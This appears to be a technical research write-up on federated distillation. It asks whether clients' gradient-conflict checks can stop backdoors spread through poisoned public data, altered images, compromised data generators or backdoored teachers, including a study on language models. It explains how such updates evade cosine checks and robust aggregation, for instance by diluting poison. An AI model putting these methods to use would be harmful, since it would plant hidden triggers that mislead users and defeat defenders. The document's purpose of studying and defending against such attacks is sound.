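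The highest published figures are close to one half. *NetDistiller* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that "up to 50%" of a student's gradients had a negative cosine with its teacher's, counting each layer separately. In two small image classifiers, about 50% of layers conflicted in the first epoch and about 38% in the last. The total inner product can be positive even when many layers disagree, so the share of whole updates that a client would reject could be quite different.

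NetDistiller's setting also differs from federated distillation. The student was part of the teacher, which had three times as many channels, and the two shared weights. The teacher learned from ImageNet labels, while the student learned mostly from the teacher's predictions on the same images. When the two gradients conflicted, NetDistiller projected the teacher's label gradient, whereas a cautious client would project the distillation gradient. Without projection, distillation still improved accuracy by 1.2 to 4 percentage points for six of the seven networks tested and left the seventh unchanged. Projection added 0.2 to 1.3 points more.

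For whole updates, the best figure comes from language models trained on tasks such as online shopping. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a gradient from task rewards with a distillation gradient from the same model given extra hints. In one training log, the two had a negative cosine in 48.2% of batches. Random gradients would conflict about half the time, so the frequency alone can't separate real conflict from noise. Compared with simply adding the two gradients, projecting the distillation gradient only when they conflicted raised success on household tasks by 1.5 to 15.9 points across three training methods. On shopping tasks, it helped two of the three methods and made almost no difference to the third. Each result comes from a single training seed, and the experiments don't show whether rejecting the conflicting updates would have worked as well.

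### Conflict with a good teacher

A consensus among honest clients can conflict with the labels even when its top class is correct. Suppose a client gives a cat photo the probabilities $(0.9, 0.08, 0.02)$ for cat, dog and ship, and the consensus is $(0.8, 0.15, 0.05)$. Training on the label would raise the client's probability for "cat" above 0.9, while training on the consensus would lower it, and the inner product of the two logit gradients is $-0.016$. DS-FL's sharpening would raise the consensus probability for "cat" to almost 1 and make the inner product positive.

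Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization*, proved when this happens. For a label $y$, a teacher's prediction $p$ and a student's prediction $q$,

$$(q-y)\cdot(q-p) = \left\|q-\frac{y+p}{2}\right\|^2 - \left\|\frac{y-p}{2}\right\|^2 .$$

This is negative whenever $q$ lies inside the ball whose diameter joins $y$ and $p$. A student trained on both targets tends to end up between them, so conflict is a normal result of successful training. The proof compares both targets on the same input, so it applies to a federated client only to the extent that the client's private and public images have similar features.

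The experiments resemble a client's situation, with a few labelled images, many unlabelled ones and a general-purpose teacher. The average cosine over ten datasets became negative during training, in both the final layer and the feature extractor. With 16 labelled images per ImageNet class, a small network trained from scratch reached 8.2% accuracy with labels alone and 51.2% with distillation added. A client that rejected every conflicting update could lose much of that improvement. Using separate output layers for the labels and the teacher, then averaging the two layers' predictions, raised accuracy to 54.5%. It also beat PCGrad's projection, but brought no advantage with a specialist teacher, whose gradients did not conflict.

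The check also measures the wrong thing if a client cares about accuracy on new data. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *DOT*, found that distillation left students with a higher loss on their training labels but in a flatter region of the loss surface, where small parameter changes affect the loss less and models tend to do better on new data. They then gave the distillation gradient more momentum than the label gradient so that it would dominate, which is the opposite of what a gradient check does. This improved ImageNet accuracy by 2.59 points for one pair of networks. They expect it to work because their teachers are better than their students, which a federated client can't assume.

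Work on multi-task learning also finds that gradient conflict is a poor guide to harm. *ForkMerge* (2023) reports that conflict correlates only weakly with worse results on the main task, and suggests that a conflicting gradient can reduce overfitting. According to *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024), conflict is reliably associated with sharper regions of the loss surface, but it is unclear whether this explains performance on new data. Testing updates on held-out examples would help here too, because the test would not count overfitting to the training labels as progress.

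### Classes the client lacks

A client usually has most to gain from knowledge about classes missing from its own data, and the check is least reliable for those classes. *Who to Trust?* indicates how much accuracy is at stake. Twenty clients each had images from only $k$ of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the public data covered all ten. A client that predicts only its own $k$ classes can score at most $10k$% on a balanced test, and the second column below shows this limit.

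| Classes per client | Ceiling without other classes | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 21.7% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 41.9% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
| 9 | 90% | 75.4% | 73.2% |

The weighted average gives a client's prediction more influence when its logits resemble those the client produces on its own data. With three classes per client, it scored at least 29 points more than any model could by knowing only those three. With two classes per client, the plain average was nearly useless because most clients were guessing on most inputs. A client would have lost little by rejecting the plain average, but half its accuracy by rejecting the weighted one.

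Local data can also oppose this knowledge. In the earlier example of a client with cats and dogs but no ships, an honest consensus on a ship photo had a negative inner product with the local gradient. Suppose the local gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the gradient for the missing classes is $(2, -5)$. If the client weights the two equally, its true objective has gradient $(2.5, -0.5)$. The update $(1, -2)$ has an inner product of $-5$ with the local gradient but $3.5$ with the true objective, so the client rejects an update that would help it. More local data makes this worse, because the client rejects such updates more reliably. If an update about ships has a component of $-0.1$ along the local gradient, with $\sigma = 1$, a client using 64 examples accepts it by luck 21% of the time, and a client using 400 accepts it 2.3% of the time.

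Experiments with parameter sharing confirm that honest clients disagree more when their data differs. In *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset* (2025), the average cosine similarity between pairs of clients' updates was consistently lower with non-IID data in all four layers measured. *Towards Layer-Wise Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) also found conflicts between honest clients, but their number did not rise steadily from the input layer to the output layer. Exempting the last few layers from the check may therefore not avoid the problem.

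In *Who to Trust?*, shared knowledge also improved clients' accuracy on their own classes compared with training alone, probably because the clients' classes overlapped. But the paper measured that accuracy after each round of local training. A distillation step could raise the local loss at first and still leave the client more accurate after local training, and a check on single steps would reject it.

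### When to trust others more than oneself

If a client has very little data, other clients' gradients may be better estimates of its true gradient than its own. Jiang, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Principled Federated Domain Adaptation*, analysed this trade-off for a target client with few labelled examples and source clients with plenty of data from different distributions. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the full gradient from one example and $d$ the distance between the true source and target gradients. Using only the target's gradient gives an expected squared error of $s^2/n$, and using only the source's gives $d^2$. A blend that puts weight $\beta$ on the source has error

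$$(1-\beta)^2\frac{s^2}{n} + \beta^2 d^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at}\quad \beta = \frac{s^2/n}{d^2 + s^2/n}.$$

If $s^2/n = 4$ and $d^2 = 1$, the best weight is 0.8 and the error is 0.8, lower than for either gradient alone. With four times as much data, the best weight falls to 0.5.

Their filter, FedGP, discards source gradients that have a negative inner product with the target's. For each remaining source gradient, it projects the target's gradient onto the source's direction, then blends the result with the target's full gradient. The table shows the target client's accuracy on three image benchmarks, using 0.1% of its data on the first and 5% on the other two.

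| Method | ColoredMNIST | VLCS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gradient only | 82.1% | 78.7% | 67.2% |
| Source gradients only | 49.0% | 72.6% | 37.5% |
| Equal blend | 52.9% | 79.5% | 64.7% |
| FedGP, equal weights | 82.4% | 80.7% | 71.2% |
| Blend with estimated weights, no filter | 82.7% | 83.8% | 74.6% |

Estimating the weights worked at least as well as filtering with fixed weights. In separate tests with noisy images, projection improved accuracy by about 15%, and discarding the negative gradients added only 1% to 2%. This suggests that rejecting updates by sign brings little benefit when everyone is honest, and that a client should also consider how noisy its own gradient is, which it could judge from the spread between its batches.

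The formula for $\beta$ doesn't transfer directly to distillation, though. A distillation gradient isn't an estimate of the local gradient, and it shrinks to zero once the client matches the consensus, even if fitting the labels would still require a large change. The analysis also assumes honest sources.

### Wrong or poisoned local labels

Jiang and colleagues assume that the target's examples are a fair sample of its true distribution. This rules out bad labels, so their effect on the check has to be derived. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of a client's examples has wrong labels. If the correctly labelled examples have an average component of 0.1 along a useful update and the mislabelled ones average $-0.4$, the overall component is $0.1 - 0.5\epsilon$, which is negative when more than 20% of the labels are wrong. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes the client more likely to reject the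 useful update.

Random label errors are less harmful early in training than later, when the model is confident. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is replaced with classes drawn at random, the average label moves towards equal probabilities for all classes. For a new model that predicts all classes equally, this shortens the gradient but doesn't change its direction. For a confident model, it can change the direction. With three classes and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the average label for a cat is $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. If a client predicts $(0.9, 0.08, 0.02)$, a correct consensus of $(0.97, 0.02, 0.01)$ would conflict with its labels.

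Systematic errors do more damage. A hospital that consistently mislabels one disease will reject a consensus that could correct it and accept a false one that repeats its mistake. Poisoned examples can have the same effect. Suppose 2% of a client's images contain a backdoor trigger, and an update that installs the backdoor has a component of 0.5 along the gradients of those images and zero along the gradients of clean ones. The average component over all the client's images is then 0.01. With $\sigma = 1$, the client accepts this update 53% of the time with 64 examples and 84% of the time with 10,000, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise that can hide the small positive component.

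### What a client can repair

Larger batches reduce sampling noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. A client with only 400 labelled examples can't match the precision of 2,500 by drawing more batches from the same 400.

Averaging over steps takes less computation. A smoothed score, such as the one Du and colleagues used for the Atari games, can miss a sudden poisoned batch, so a client that expects attacks should instead average its local gradients and compare each new distillation gradient with that average. Averaging over ten separate batches of 64 would cut the error for $m = 0.1$ from 21% to about 0.6% if the model hardly changes between batches. If a client splits a batch into smaller pieces to save memory, it should add up their gradients and test the sum, as CORD does, because projecting each piece separately generally gives a different update.

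A client can correct the shrinkage of the cosine by comparing the gradients of two of its own batches. If the cosine between them is 0.06, dividing a measured cosine by $\sqrt{0.06}$, or about 0.25, estimates the true cosine. This estimate is noisy, so the client should average over several pairs of batches.

Computing a separate gradient for each class shows harm that an average hides. If 90% of a client's examples are cats and 10% are dogs, an update with components of 0.1 for cats and $-0.5$ for dogs averages 0.04 and passes. Checking the dog gradient separately would usually detect the conflict, but with six dogs in a batch of 60, the estimated component would have the wrong sign about 11% of the time. Requiring every class to pass rejects too many good updates when batches are small. If an update has a true component of 0.1 in each of ten classes, estimates from 64 examples per class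 would all have the right sign only 9% of the time, assuming independent errors.

*Learning Critically* (2025) uses class-level evidence less rigidly. Its clients distil from the global model and weight its knowledge by how credible it seems for each class and sample. The method improved accuracy on three datasets with non-IID data, but its aim was to stop clients forgetting what they had learned from others, not to resist attacks. A client can't compute a gradient for a class it has no labelled examples of, so it can only learn that class by accepting predictions it can't check.

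## How does poisoned public data corrupt distillation when the teachers are honest?

Honest teachers can still pass on a backdoor. A student copies its teachers only on the inputs it trains on, and an attacker who supplies some of those inputs can choose ones that the teachers get wrong.

In experiments, poisoned public data has corrupted distillation from a single clean teacher. It also spread a backdoor among clients in a federated experiment, but that attack relied on false public labels. Nobody seems to have tested the case that matters most for DS-FL and Cronus, in which several honest clients predict on manipulated, unlabeled images, so claims about that case have to be derived.

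### The inputs decide what the student copies

If a teacher mislabels 2% of ordinary photos, a student trained on ordinary photos gets few wrong labels, and those errors have little in common. But an attacker can supply hundreds of images that all cause the teacher to make the same mistake, and the student will learn that mistake just as it learns the teacher's correct labels.

The choice of inputs matters even without an attacker. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) cut an unlabelled public dataset from 3,000 examples to 250 with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as every class was present. Accuracy fell when the mix of classes became skewed, and the consensus then did not help clients whose private data contained the missing classes.

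Roux and colleagues assume that honest clients' private data comes from the same distribution as the public data. Manipulated inputs break this assumption. Honest clients have never trained on anything like these inputs, so we have no reason to expect their predictions to be right.

### How public data becomes untrusted

The simplest way to poison public data is to plant files on the web. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, points out that one state-of-the-art image classifier learned from a billion Instagram images. Nobody can check that many by hand, and trying to would cancel the savings that make unlabelled data attractive. Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, note that poisoned data can also come from open repositories, outside data providers and collections with several contributors.

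A server may also poison the data deliberately. In *DABS* (2023), a malicious server in ordinary federated learning trains a small backdoored network on poisoned public data and replaces part of the global model with it. Clients in FedMD never receive a model from the server, so a malicious server there would have to tamper with the public inputs or the consensus.

The server may also poison the public data by accident. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) describes a server that generates public data with a downloaded language model that someone has already compromised.

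Two other studies help explain these attacks. Liu, Yuan and colleagues put the poisoned inputs on individual clients (*Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data*), and Fu, Zheng and colleagues put the backdoor in the teacher (*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, 2026). None of the five studies in the table had a client compare a distillation gradient with its own gradient.

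| Study | Federated? | What the attacker controls | Gradient check tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | No | Some distillation images and their labels | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, using FedMD | The generator of the public data | No |
| Carlini | No | A small part of the unlabelled data | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, exchanging parameters | Unlabelled data on some clients | Only by the server, on parameter updates |
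| Fu and colleagues | No | The teacher and a few prompts | No |

### A clean teacher and altered images

Ma and colleagues trained a teacher on clean CIFAR-10 images and distilled it into a student network about half its size. The attacker wanted the student to classify images of deer as frogs whenever a small white square appeared in the corner.

Ordinary backdoor poisoning does not corrupt distillation when the teacher is honest. If the attacker adds the trigger square to deer photos and labels them "frog", the clean teacher ignores the square and still answers "deer". Students that learned only from the labels picked up the backdoor almost perfectly, but the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero as the researchers shifted the weight from the labels to the teacher's predictions. Honest predictions on ordinary triggered images protect a student by teaching it to ignore the trigger.

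The new attack also alters the photos themselves. A person still sees a deer, but the alteration makes the clean teacher classify the photo as "frog", whether or not the square is there. Distillation then repeatedly trains the student on the square paired with the label "frog". To measure the attack's success, the researchers added the square to unaltered deer photos.

| Images added to the clean data | Accuracy, labels and teacher | Backdoor success, labels and teacher | Accuracy, teacher only | Backdoor success, teacher only |
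|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 4% | 77% | 3% |
| Altered in many small steps | 79% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Altered in a single step | 70% | 68% | 82% | 24% |
| Altered by a smallest-change method | 78% | 13% | 82% | 6% |

The teacher-only columns most closely match DS-FL and Cronus. They also show that distillation can install a backdoor without false labels. Six of the eleven image alterations tested had success rates of at least 92% both with and without labels.

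The distillation gradient helps explain why the student learns the square. Suppose that one feature in the network's last layer equals 1 when the square is present and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the weight connecting it to "frog". At temperature 1,

$$\frac{\partial L_{KD}}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S_{trig}}\big(q_{frog}(x)-\bar p_{frog}(x)\big),$$

where $L_{KD}$ is the distillation loss and $S_{trig}$ is the set of triggered images in the batch. If the student gives "frog" a probability of 0.05, the teacher gives it 0.95, and 1% of the batch is triggered, the derivative is $-0.009$. That is a small push, but clean images contribute exactly zero, so nothing in the public data pushes the weight back.

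The student could also learn to recognise the alteration instead of the square, in which case the square alone would have no effect. Ma and colleagues give this as one reason some methods failed. The other is that some alterations do not make the teacher give a stable wrong answer.

### How strong is this evidence?

Ma and colleagues report that the backdoor succeeded about 75% of the time when they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's deer training images. That is 500 of 5,000 deer images, or 1% of the whole training set. When they poisoned every deer image, the success rate rose above 95%. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 75% throughout. Making the student smaller did not stop the attack, and the backdoor worked at least 99% of the time at every size from 11.2 million parameters down to 3.0 million.

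The students' highest accuracy was 82%, far below the 96% that a small network in Carlini's experiments reaches with full supervision. The results may therefore not hold for students trained to normal accuracy.

The paper's ImageNet results are harder to interpret. The researchers used a generator to make images partway between a Chihuahua and an Egyptian cat, and report backdoor success of 90% to 98% for three pairs of architectures. One student that learned only from the teacher dropped from 77% to 51% accuracy, which a user would notice. Another student classified 39% of triggered Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats even without poisoning.

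A later test added the trigger to otherwise unaltered Chihuahua photos, and the attack succeeded only 2% to 19% of the time. The paper attributes this to the square alone generalising weakly. That seems to conflict with the main results, which the paper also describes as coming from triggered Chihuahua images. The ImageNet students may have learned to recognise the generated images more than the trigger.

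Altered images would be harder to use against federated distillation in one respect, because the attacker in these experiments could test each image on the teacher. In FedMD the teacher is an average of many private models, so an outsider would have to guess which images fool most of them. Clients first train on the same public data, which probably makes their mistakes more alike and the guessing easier. A malicious server would not have to guess, because it receives every client's predictions and could keep the images that work.

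### A compromised generator

Li and colleagues attacked FedMD directly. They used GPT-4 to generate public text and Dall-E to generate public images, with 10,000 examples for each task. In every class except the target, 20% of the examples contained a trigger and carried the target class as their label. The clients' private data was clean and every client followed the protocol. The backdoor spreads as follows:

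1. Each client trains on the labelled public data and learns the backdoor along with the task.
2. Each client trains on its private data. This weakens the backdoor but probably doesn't remove it, because the private dataset is small and has no triggered examples with correct labels.
3. The clients predict on the public inputs. They all learned the same false rule, so the consensus on triggered inputs leans towards the target class.
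4. Each client trains to match the consensus, which restores the backdoor in clients that were losing it. Steps 3 and 4 repeat in every round, along with more private training.

Suppose that in a two-class task, three clients assign the target class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on a triggered sentence. The average is 0.7. If the clients train to match it, the third will also choose the target class, so the backdoor will work on all three instead of two. But the other two will become less confident, so a plain average spreads the backdoor without making it stronger overall. DS-FL's sharpening would raise the 0.7 to 0.98, which would strengthen the backdoor in every client.

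The experiments used either 50 clients, with 10% taking part in each round, or five clients that always took part. For comparison, the researchers also tested an attack in which one malicious client trained on mislabelled examples containing the trigger. The table shows averages over all clients with non-IID data.

| Task and number of clients | Backdoor success, no attack | Backdoor success, malicious client | Backdoor success, poisoned public data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, poisoned public data |
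|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 50 | 4.3% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Sentiment, 5 | 6.0% | 74.1% | 63.9% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| News topics, 50 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 72.2% | 89.7% | 87.0% |
| News topics, 5 | 2.1% | 41.9% | 19.8% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 7.5% | 7.4% | 83.8% | 48.2% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 7.7% | 8.1% | 87.4% | 44.1% | 39.3% |

Poisoned public data was a far more effective attack than a malicious client when there were 50 clients, because it reached all of them and the malicious client rarely took part. With five clients, the malicious client was more effective on both text tasks. The poisoned data also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points, which made the attack noticeable there. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with IID data, the attack still succeeded around 75% of the time when 5% of the examples were poisoned instead of 20%.

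### Separating the labels from the distillation

False labels planted the backdoor in this attack. Li and colleagues don't report how well the backdoor worked before the consensus rounds or without them, so it is unclear how much those rounds added. When they cut the share of the public data that clients used for distillation from 100% to 20%, the success rate fell by no more than 12%. This fits their claim that the rounds reinforce the backdoor, but it also suggests that the initial training produced most of the backdoor's effect.

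The comparison with a malicious client gives better evidence that distillation can spread a backdoor. There, the public data contained triggered examples with correct labels, so clients could learn the false answer only through the consensus. On the sentiment task with five clients, one fully backdoored client alone would have raised the average success rate from 6% to about 25%. The measured average was 74%, so the other clients must have learned the backdoor too.

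The CIFAR-10 result of 8% is weak evidence about whether image backdoors spread to other clients this way, because the attack evidently failed on the malicious client's own model. One fully backdoored client would have raised that average to about 26% on its own.

DS-FL and Cronus have no public labels, so they skip the step that planted the backdoor. If the clients are clean, distilling on ordinary triggered images would not harm them and might teach them to ignore the trigger, as distillation from the clean teacher did on CIFAR-10. An attacker who controls only the public inputs would need to alter images so that honest clients misclassify them.

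### When the teacher carries the backdoor

Once FedMD's clients have trained on poisoned labels, they are backdoored teachers, and the public data only has to contain the trigger for them to pass the backdoor on. Fu and colleagues measured how little exposure to the trigger this takes in language models. They gave the teacher a backdoor, then used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes responses and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. The distillation data contained prompts but no harmful answers.

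With the trigger in 0.5% of prompts, the backdoor worked on 31.7% to 71.7% of triggered prompts, depending on the models. With the trigger in 2% of prompts, it worked on up to 89.2%. The backdoor still spread when the researchers discarded every harmful response the student wrote during training, so the student must have learned it from the teacher's probabilities. In a comparison where on-policy distillation reached a success rate of 89.2%, conventional distillation on fixed responses reached 53% to 62%. The conventional method is closer to federated distillation on fixed public inputs.

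To find the source of the effect, Fu and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger. If $\ell_C$ and $\ell_T$ are the teacher's log probabilities for the clean and triggered versions, then

$$M = \frac{\ell_C+\ell_T}{2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ell_C-\ell_T}{2}$$

separate what the teacher's answers have in common from what the trigger changes. When the student learned from $M$ alone in both cases, it behaved almost the same with and without the trigger.

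For an honest teacher, $\Delta$ is close to zero, so showing it triggers is not enough to teach the student anything harmful. The attacker has to get the wrong answer from somewhere else, such as false labels or altered images. Fu and colleagues propose a defence that rewrites suspicious words in a prompt and treats the teacher as untrustworthy if its probabilities change. In their tests, this cut the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. The defence would probably miss altered images, because the teacher outputs "frog" with or without the square and $\Delta$ stays small.

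### Earlier attacks on unlabelled data

Researchers had already found a similar weakness in semi-supervised learning, where a model trains on a few labelled examples and then predicts labels for many unlabelled ones. The model acts as its own teacher, so it can train on its own wrong labels even when no attacker controls it.

Carlini exploited this by adding a series of images that change gradually from a correctly labelled example into the image he wanted the model to get wrong. The model labels the start of the series correctly, then extends that label from each image to similar ones until it reaches the target. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data succeeded in 67% of attempts, and poisoning 0.5% succeeded in 91%, averaged over three image datasets and up to three training methods. Ordinary accuracy did not change. These attacks each target a single image, but *The Perils of Learning from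 Unlabeled Data* describes a backdoor attack that works even when the attacker knows nothing about the victim's training system.

Attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three most accurate training methods, but rarely against four older and much less accurate ones. Carlini suspects that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including the attacker's. More labelled data helped only sometimes. As the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks fell from five in eight to one in eight for one method, but stayed at seven in eight for another.

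Federated distillation has a similar loop, so a gradual series of images might mislead clients in the same way. But the series would have to work on many models at once, each trained on different labelled data.

Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to federated learning with 100 clients, 30 of them compromised. Clients held only unlabelled data. They labelled it with the server's model, trained on it, and returned their parameters. With IID data, poisoning 0.1% of the data gave attack success rates of 58% to 84%. When each client had only two classes, the same amount of poisoning gave rates of 86% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on MNIST.

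Their defence comes closest to a gradient check of any in these studies. The server adds up each client's past updates and measures the cosine between that sum and its own. It also compares the distributions of the updates and gives more weight to models that do well on a test set. On CIFAR-10 with 0.1% poisoning, the defence cut the attack's success rate to 12%, but the experiments don't show how much of this came from the cosine. The server could also drop the compromised clients and keep the clean ones, which would not work if every client trained on the same poisoned public data.

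### Why robust aggregation doesn't help

Robust aggregation guards against lying clients by looking for predictions that differ from the rest. It can fail on a manipulated input because the honest clients may all make the same mistake. If every client gives a manipulated deer photo a 95% probability of "frog", the mean, the median and the geometric median are all 95%, and filters such as Cronus and ExpGuard have no outlier to remove. Roux and colleagues proved a limit on the influence of lying clients, but that limit is zero here because no client is lying, even though the consensus is wrong.

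When only some clients make the mistake, robust aggregation helps if they are a minority and hurts if they are a majority. Suppose four clients out of five give "frog" a probability of 0.9 and the fifth, which is right, gives it 0.1. The mean is 0.74, but the median is 0.9, so the correct prediction has no effect on the robust result. ExpGuard might do lasting damage here, since it carries each client's weight over from round to round. A client that keeps recognising the deer could lose its influence on all inputs, including the clean ones. If only two of the five are wrong, the median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.42, so the median is better. An attacker therefore has to fool a majority of the honest clients, but doesn't have to control any of them.

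Li and colleagues likewise argue that their attack could evade existing defences because all clients behave normally, but they don't test it against any.

Giving more weight to clients that know a class well doesn't solve the problem either. *Who to Trust?* proves that federated distillation converges near the best solution, with a gap that depends on the quality of the combined predictions. If every client gets an image wrong, no choice of weights can make the combined prediction right. Weighting could even favour the clients that are most confidently wrong, if the altered deer looks to them like the frogs in their own data. *Whom to Trust?* claims that its method has a fail-safe that keeps collaboration from doing harm when the public data is poor, but it bases that claim on experiments with uneven mixes of classes, not with images designed to mislead the clients.

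## Why can a harmful update agree with the local gradient?

An update can install a backdoor and still agree with the local gradient, because a backdoor acts on inputs that the client's own labelled data doesn't contain. Larger batches and better thresholds don't remove this limit, because it comes from comparing the update's direction with a gradient computed only on that data, not from noise.

### The part of an update that the check ignores

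Any distillation gradient splits into a part along the local gradient and a remainder $r$ perpendicular to it:

$$g_{KD} = a\,g_{loc} + r, \qquad a = \frac{g_{loc}\cdot g_{KD}}{\|g_{loc}\|^2}, \qquad r\cdot g_{loc} = 0.$$

The inner product of the two gradients is $a\|g_{loc}\|^2$, which doesn't involve $r$. The cosine falls as $r$ gets longer, but it doesn't depend on the direction of $r$. In a model with 4.3 million parameters, the check therefore measures the update along only one of 4.3 million directions. Most of a typical update lies in the other directions. At a cosine of 0.02, $r$ has 99.98% of the update's length.

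A small step against $r$ leaves the average local loss unchanged to first order. The client cannot tell from this how the step changes the model's predictions on photos that contain a trigger, or on photos of an animal the client has never had labels for.

### A classifier with three weights

Suppose a client uses a very small model to tell frogs from deer using three features. The first two describe the animal, and the third is the strength of a white square in the corner, the attacker's trigger. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum $w\cdot x$ into a probability $q$ of "frog" with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. For an example with label $y$ (1 for frog, 0 for deer), the gradient of the loss is $(q-y)\,x$.

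The client's frogs have features $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and its deer have $(-0.6, -0.8, 0)$. The third feature is 0 because none of the client's photos contains the square. If all three weights start at zero, the model gives every photo a probability of 0.5, and frogs and deer both produce the gradient $g_{loc} = (-0.3, -0.4, 0)$. Its third entry is $(q-y)\times 0$, so it stays zero at every later step.

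The public batch has two inputs. One is an ordinary frog, $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the other shows only a strong square, $(0, 0, 3.6)$. The consensus calls both of them frogs with certainty. Their gradients are $(-0.3, -0.4, 0)$ and $(0, 0, -1.8)$, and the average is

$$g_{KD} = (-0.15,\,-0.2,\,-0.9).$$

The inner product with $g_{loc}$ is $0.045 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.125$ and the cosine is about 0.27, so a check with a threshold of zero accepts this update. But the part of the update along $g_{loc}$ is only $(-0.15, -0.2, 0)$, and the remainder, $(0, 0, -0.9)$, changes only the trigger weight.

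After one step of size 1, the weights are $(0.15, 0.2, 0.9)$. The loss on the client's own data has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58, as the check predicted. The model now gives a deer a 44% probability of being a frog, so it classifies the deer correctly. Adding the square to the same deer raises the probability to 95%. Measuring the local loss before and after the step wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the loss did improve.

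In a real network, no trigger has a weight to itself. Features overlap, so a harmful update would usually have a small component along the local gradient, and that component could be positive or negative. The doodle experiment with FLTrust suggests that the component is still positive when the update is mostly clean.

### What the obvious repairs do

| Response | Update the client uses |
|---|---|
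| Reject below 0 | (−0.15, −0.20, −0.90) |
| Project out conflict | (−0.15, −0.20, −0.90) |
| Weight by cosine | (−0.04, −0.05, −0.24) |
| Cap length at 0.1 | (−0.02, −0.02, −0.10) |
| Keep only the part along $g_{loc}$ | (−0.15, −0.20, 0) |

Projection changes nothing here, because Yu and colleagues designed it to leave gradients unchanged when their cosine is positive. Even when the gradients conflict, it keeps all of $r$, which contains the backdoor.

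Weighting an update by the cosine or capping its length shrinks the harmful and useful parts by the same factor. It also only slows the attack. If later updates pointed the same way, ten capped steps would move the trigger weight by 0.96, more than the single uncapped step did. Training on the client's own data never moves the weight back. Weight decay would move it back a little, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

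Keeping only the part along $g_{loc}$ does remove the trigger component completely. The price is that the client learns almost nothing from the others.

### Why safety costs new knowledge

The safe update is $a\,g_{loc}$, so the client takes only the number $a$ from everyone else's predictions. In the example $a$ is 0.5, so the client takes half a step along its own gradient, which it could have done alone by changing its learning rate. A client with three of CIFAR-10's ten classes that followed this rule could not expect to beat the 30% accuracy ceiling for a model with no knowledge of the other seven.

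The client can lose useful information even when its data has no missing classes. A gradient computed on 64 examples is a noisy estimate of the true one, and a good consensus could correct some of that noise. But the correction points away from the noisy gradient, so most of it falls in $r$, which the client discards.

A rule that uses only the local and distillation gradients can't keep the good part of $r$ and reject the harmful part, because useful knowledge and a backdoor can produce the same two vectors. Suppose the third feature measures a mane instead of a white square, the two classes are "large carnivore" and "other", and the client has wolves but no lions. The consensus labels the input with a strong mane a large carnivore. The local gradient is still $(-0.3, -0.4, 0)$ and the distillation gradient is still $(-0.15, -0.2, -0.9)$, but the $-0.9$ now carries the knowledge the client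 joined to get.

A compromise would keep some fraction of $r$, say a fifth. The client would then learn about both lions and backdoors at a fifth of the speed. That may be worthwhile for a client that has little to learn and could be badly harmed by a backdoor, but it doesn't improve the ratio of useful to harmful learning.

A client that uses its examples separately can get more than one number out of the consensus. With 400 labelled images and ten classes, its model makes 4,000 predictions on its own data, and to first order these depend on at most 4,000 directions in parameter space. The client could keep the part of $g_{KD}$ that lies in those directions, and might then learn that a certain wolf looks rather like a dog, which it can't learn from its labels. In the three-weight model, this wider rule still removes everything on the third weight, whether that weight stands for a square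 or a mane. In a network with 4.3 million parameters, at least 4,296,000 directions have no first-order effect on any of the client's own predictions.

### Harmful inputs among useful ones

A stricter threshold would have rejected the update in the example, since its cosine is 0.27. But half of that public batch was poisoned, and an attacker can poison a smaller share. If 10% of the inputs are triggered, the average gradient becomes $(-0.27, -0.36, -0.18)$ and the cosine rises to 0.93. The push on the trigger weight falls to a fifth, so the attack takes about five times as many steps. At 1%, the cosine is above 0.99. The attacker can pick almost any cosine by diluting the poison, while honest updates in large networks often have cosines close to zero. A high threshold would therefore tend to reject the honest updates and pass the diluted attack.

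Scoring each public input separately doesn't solve this either. A strict per-sample check would reject the input that shows only the square, because its inner product is exactly zero. But the attacker can put the square on something frog-like instead. An input with features $(0.3, 0.4, 1.8)$ produces the gradient $(-0.15, -0.2, -0.9)$ on its own and passes the check.

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) found that mixing also helps attackers in ordinary federated learning, where their malicious clients trained on both clean and backdoor images. The attack was weak when the clients used too few backdoor images or only backdoor images. Wang and colleagues advise the attacker to tune the ratio, and report that all their attacks work well when more than half of the images carry the backdoor. Those attackers sent parameters to a server, so the ratio probably doesn't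 carry over to public data.

### Poisons that match a chosen gradient

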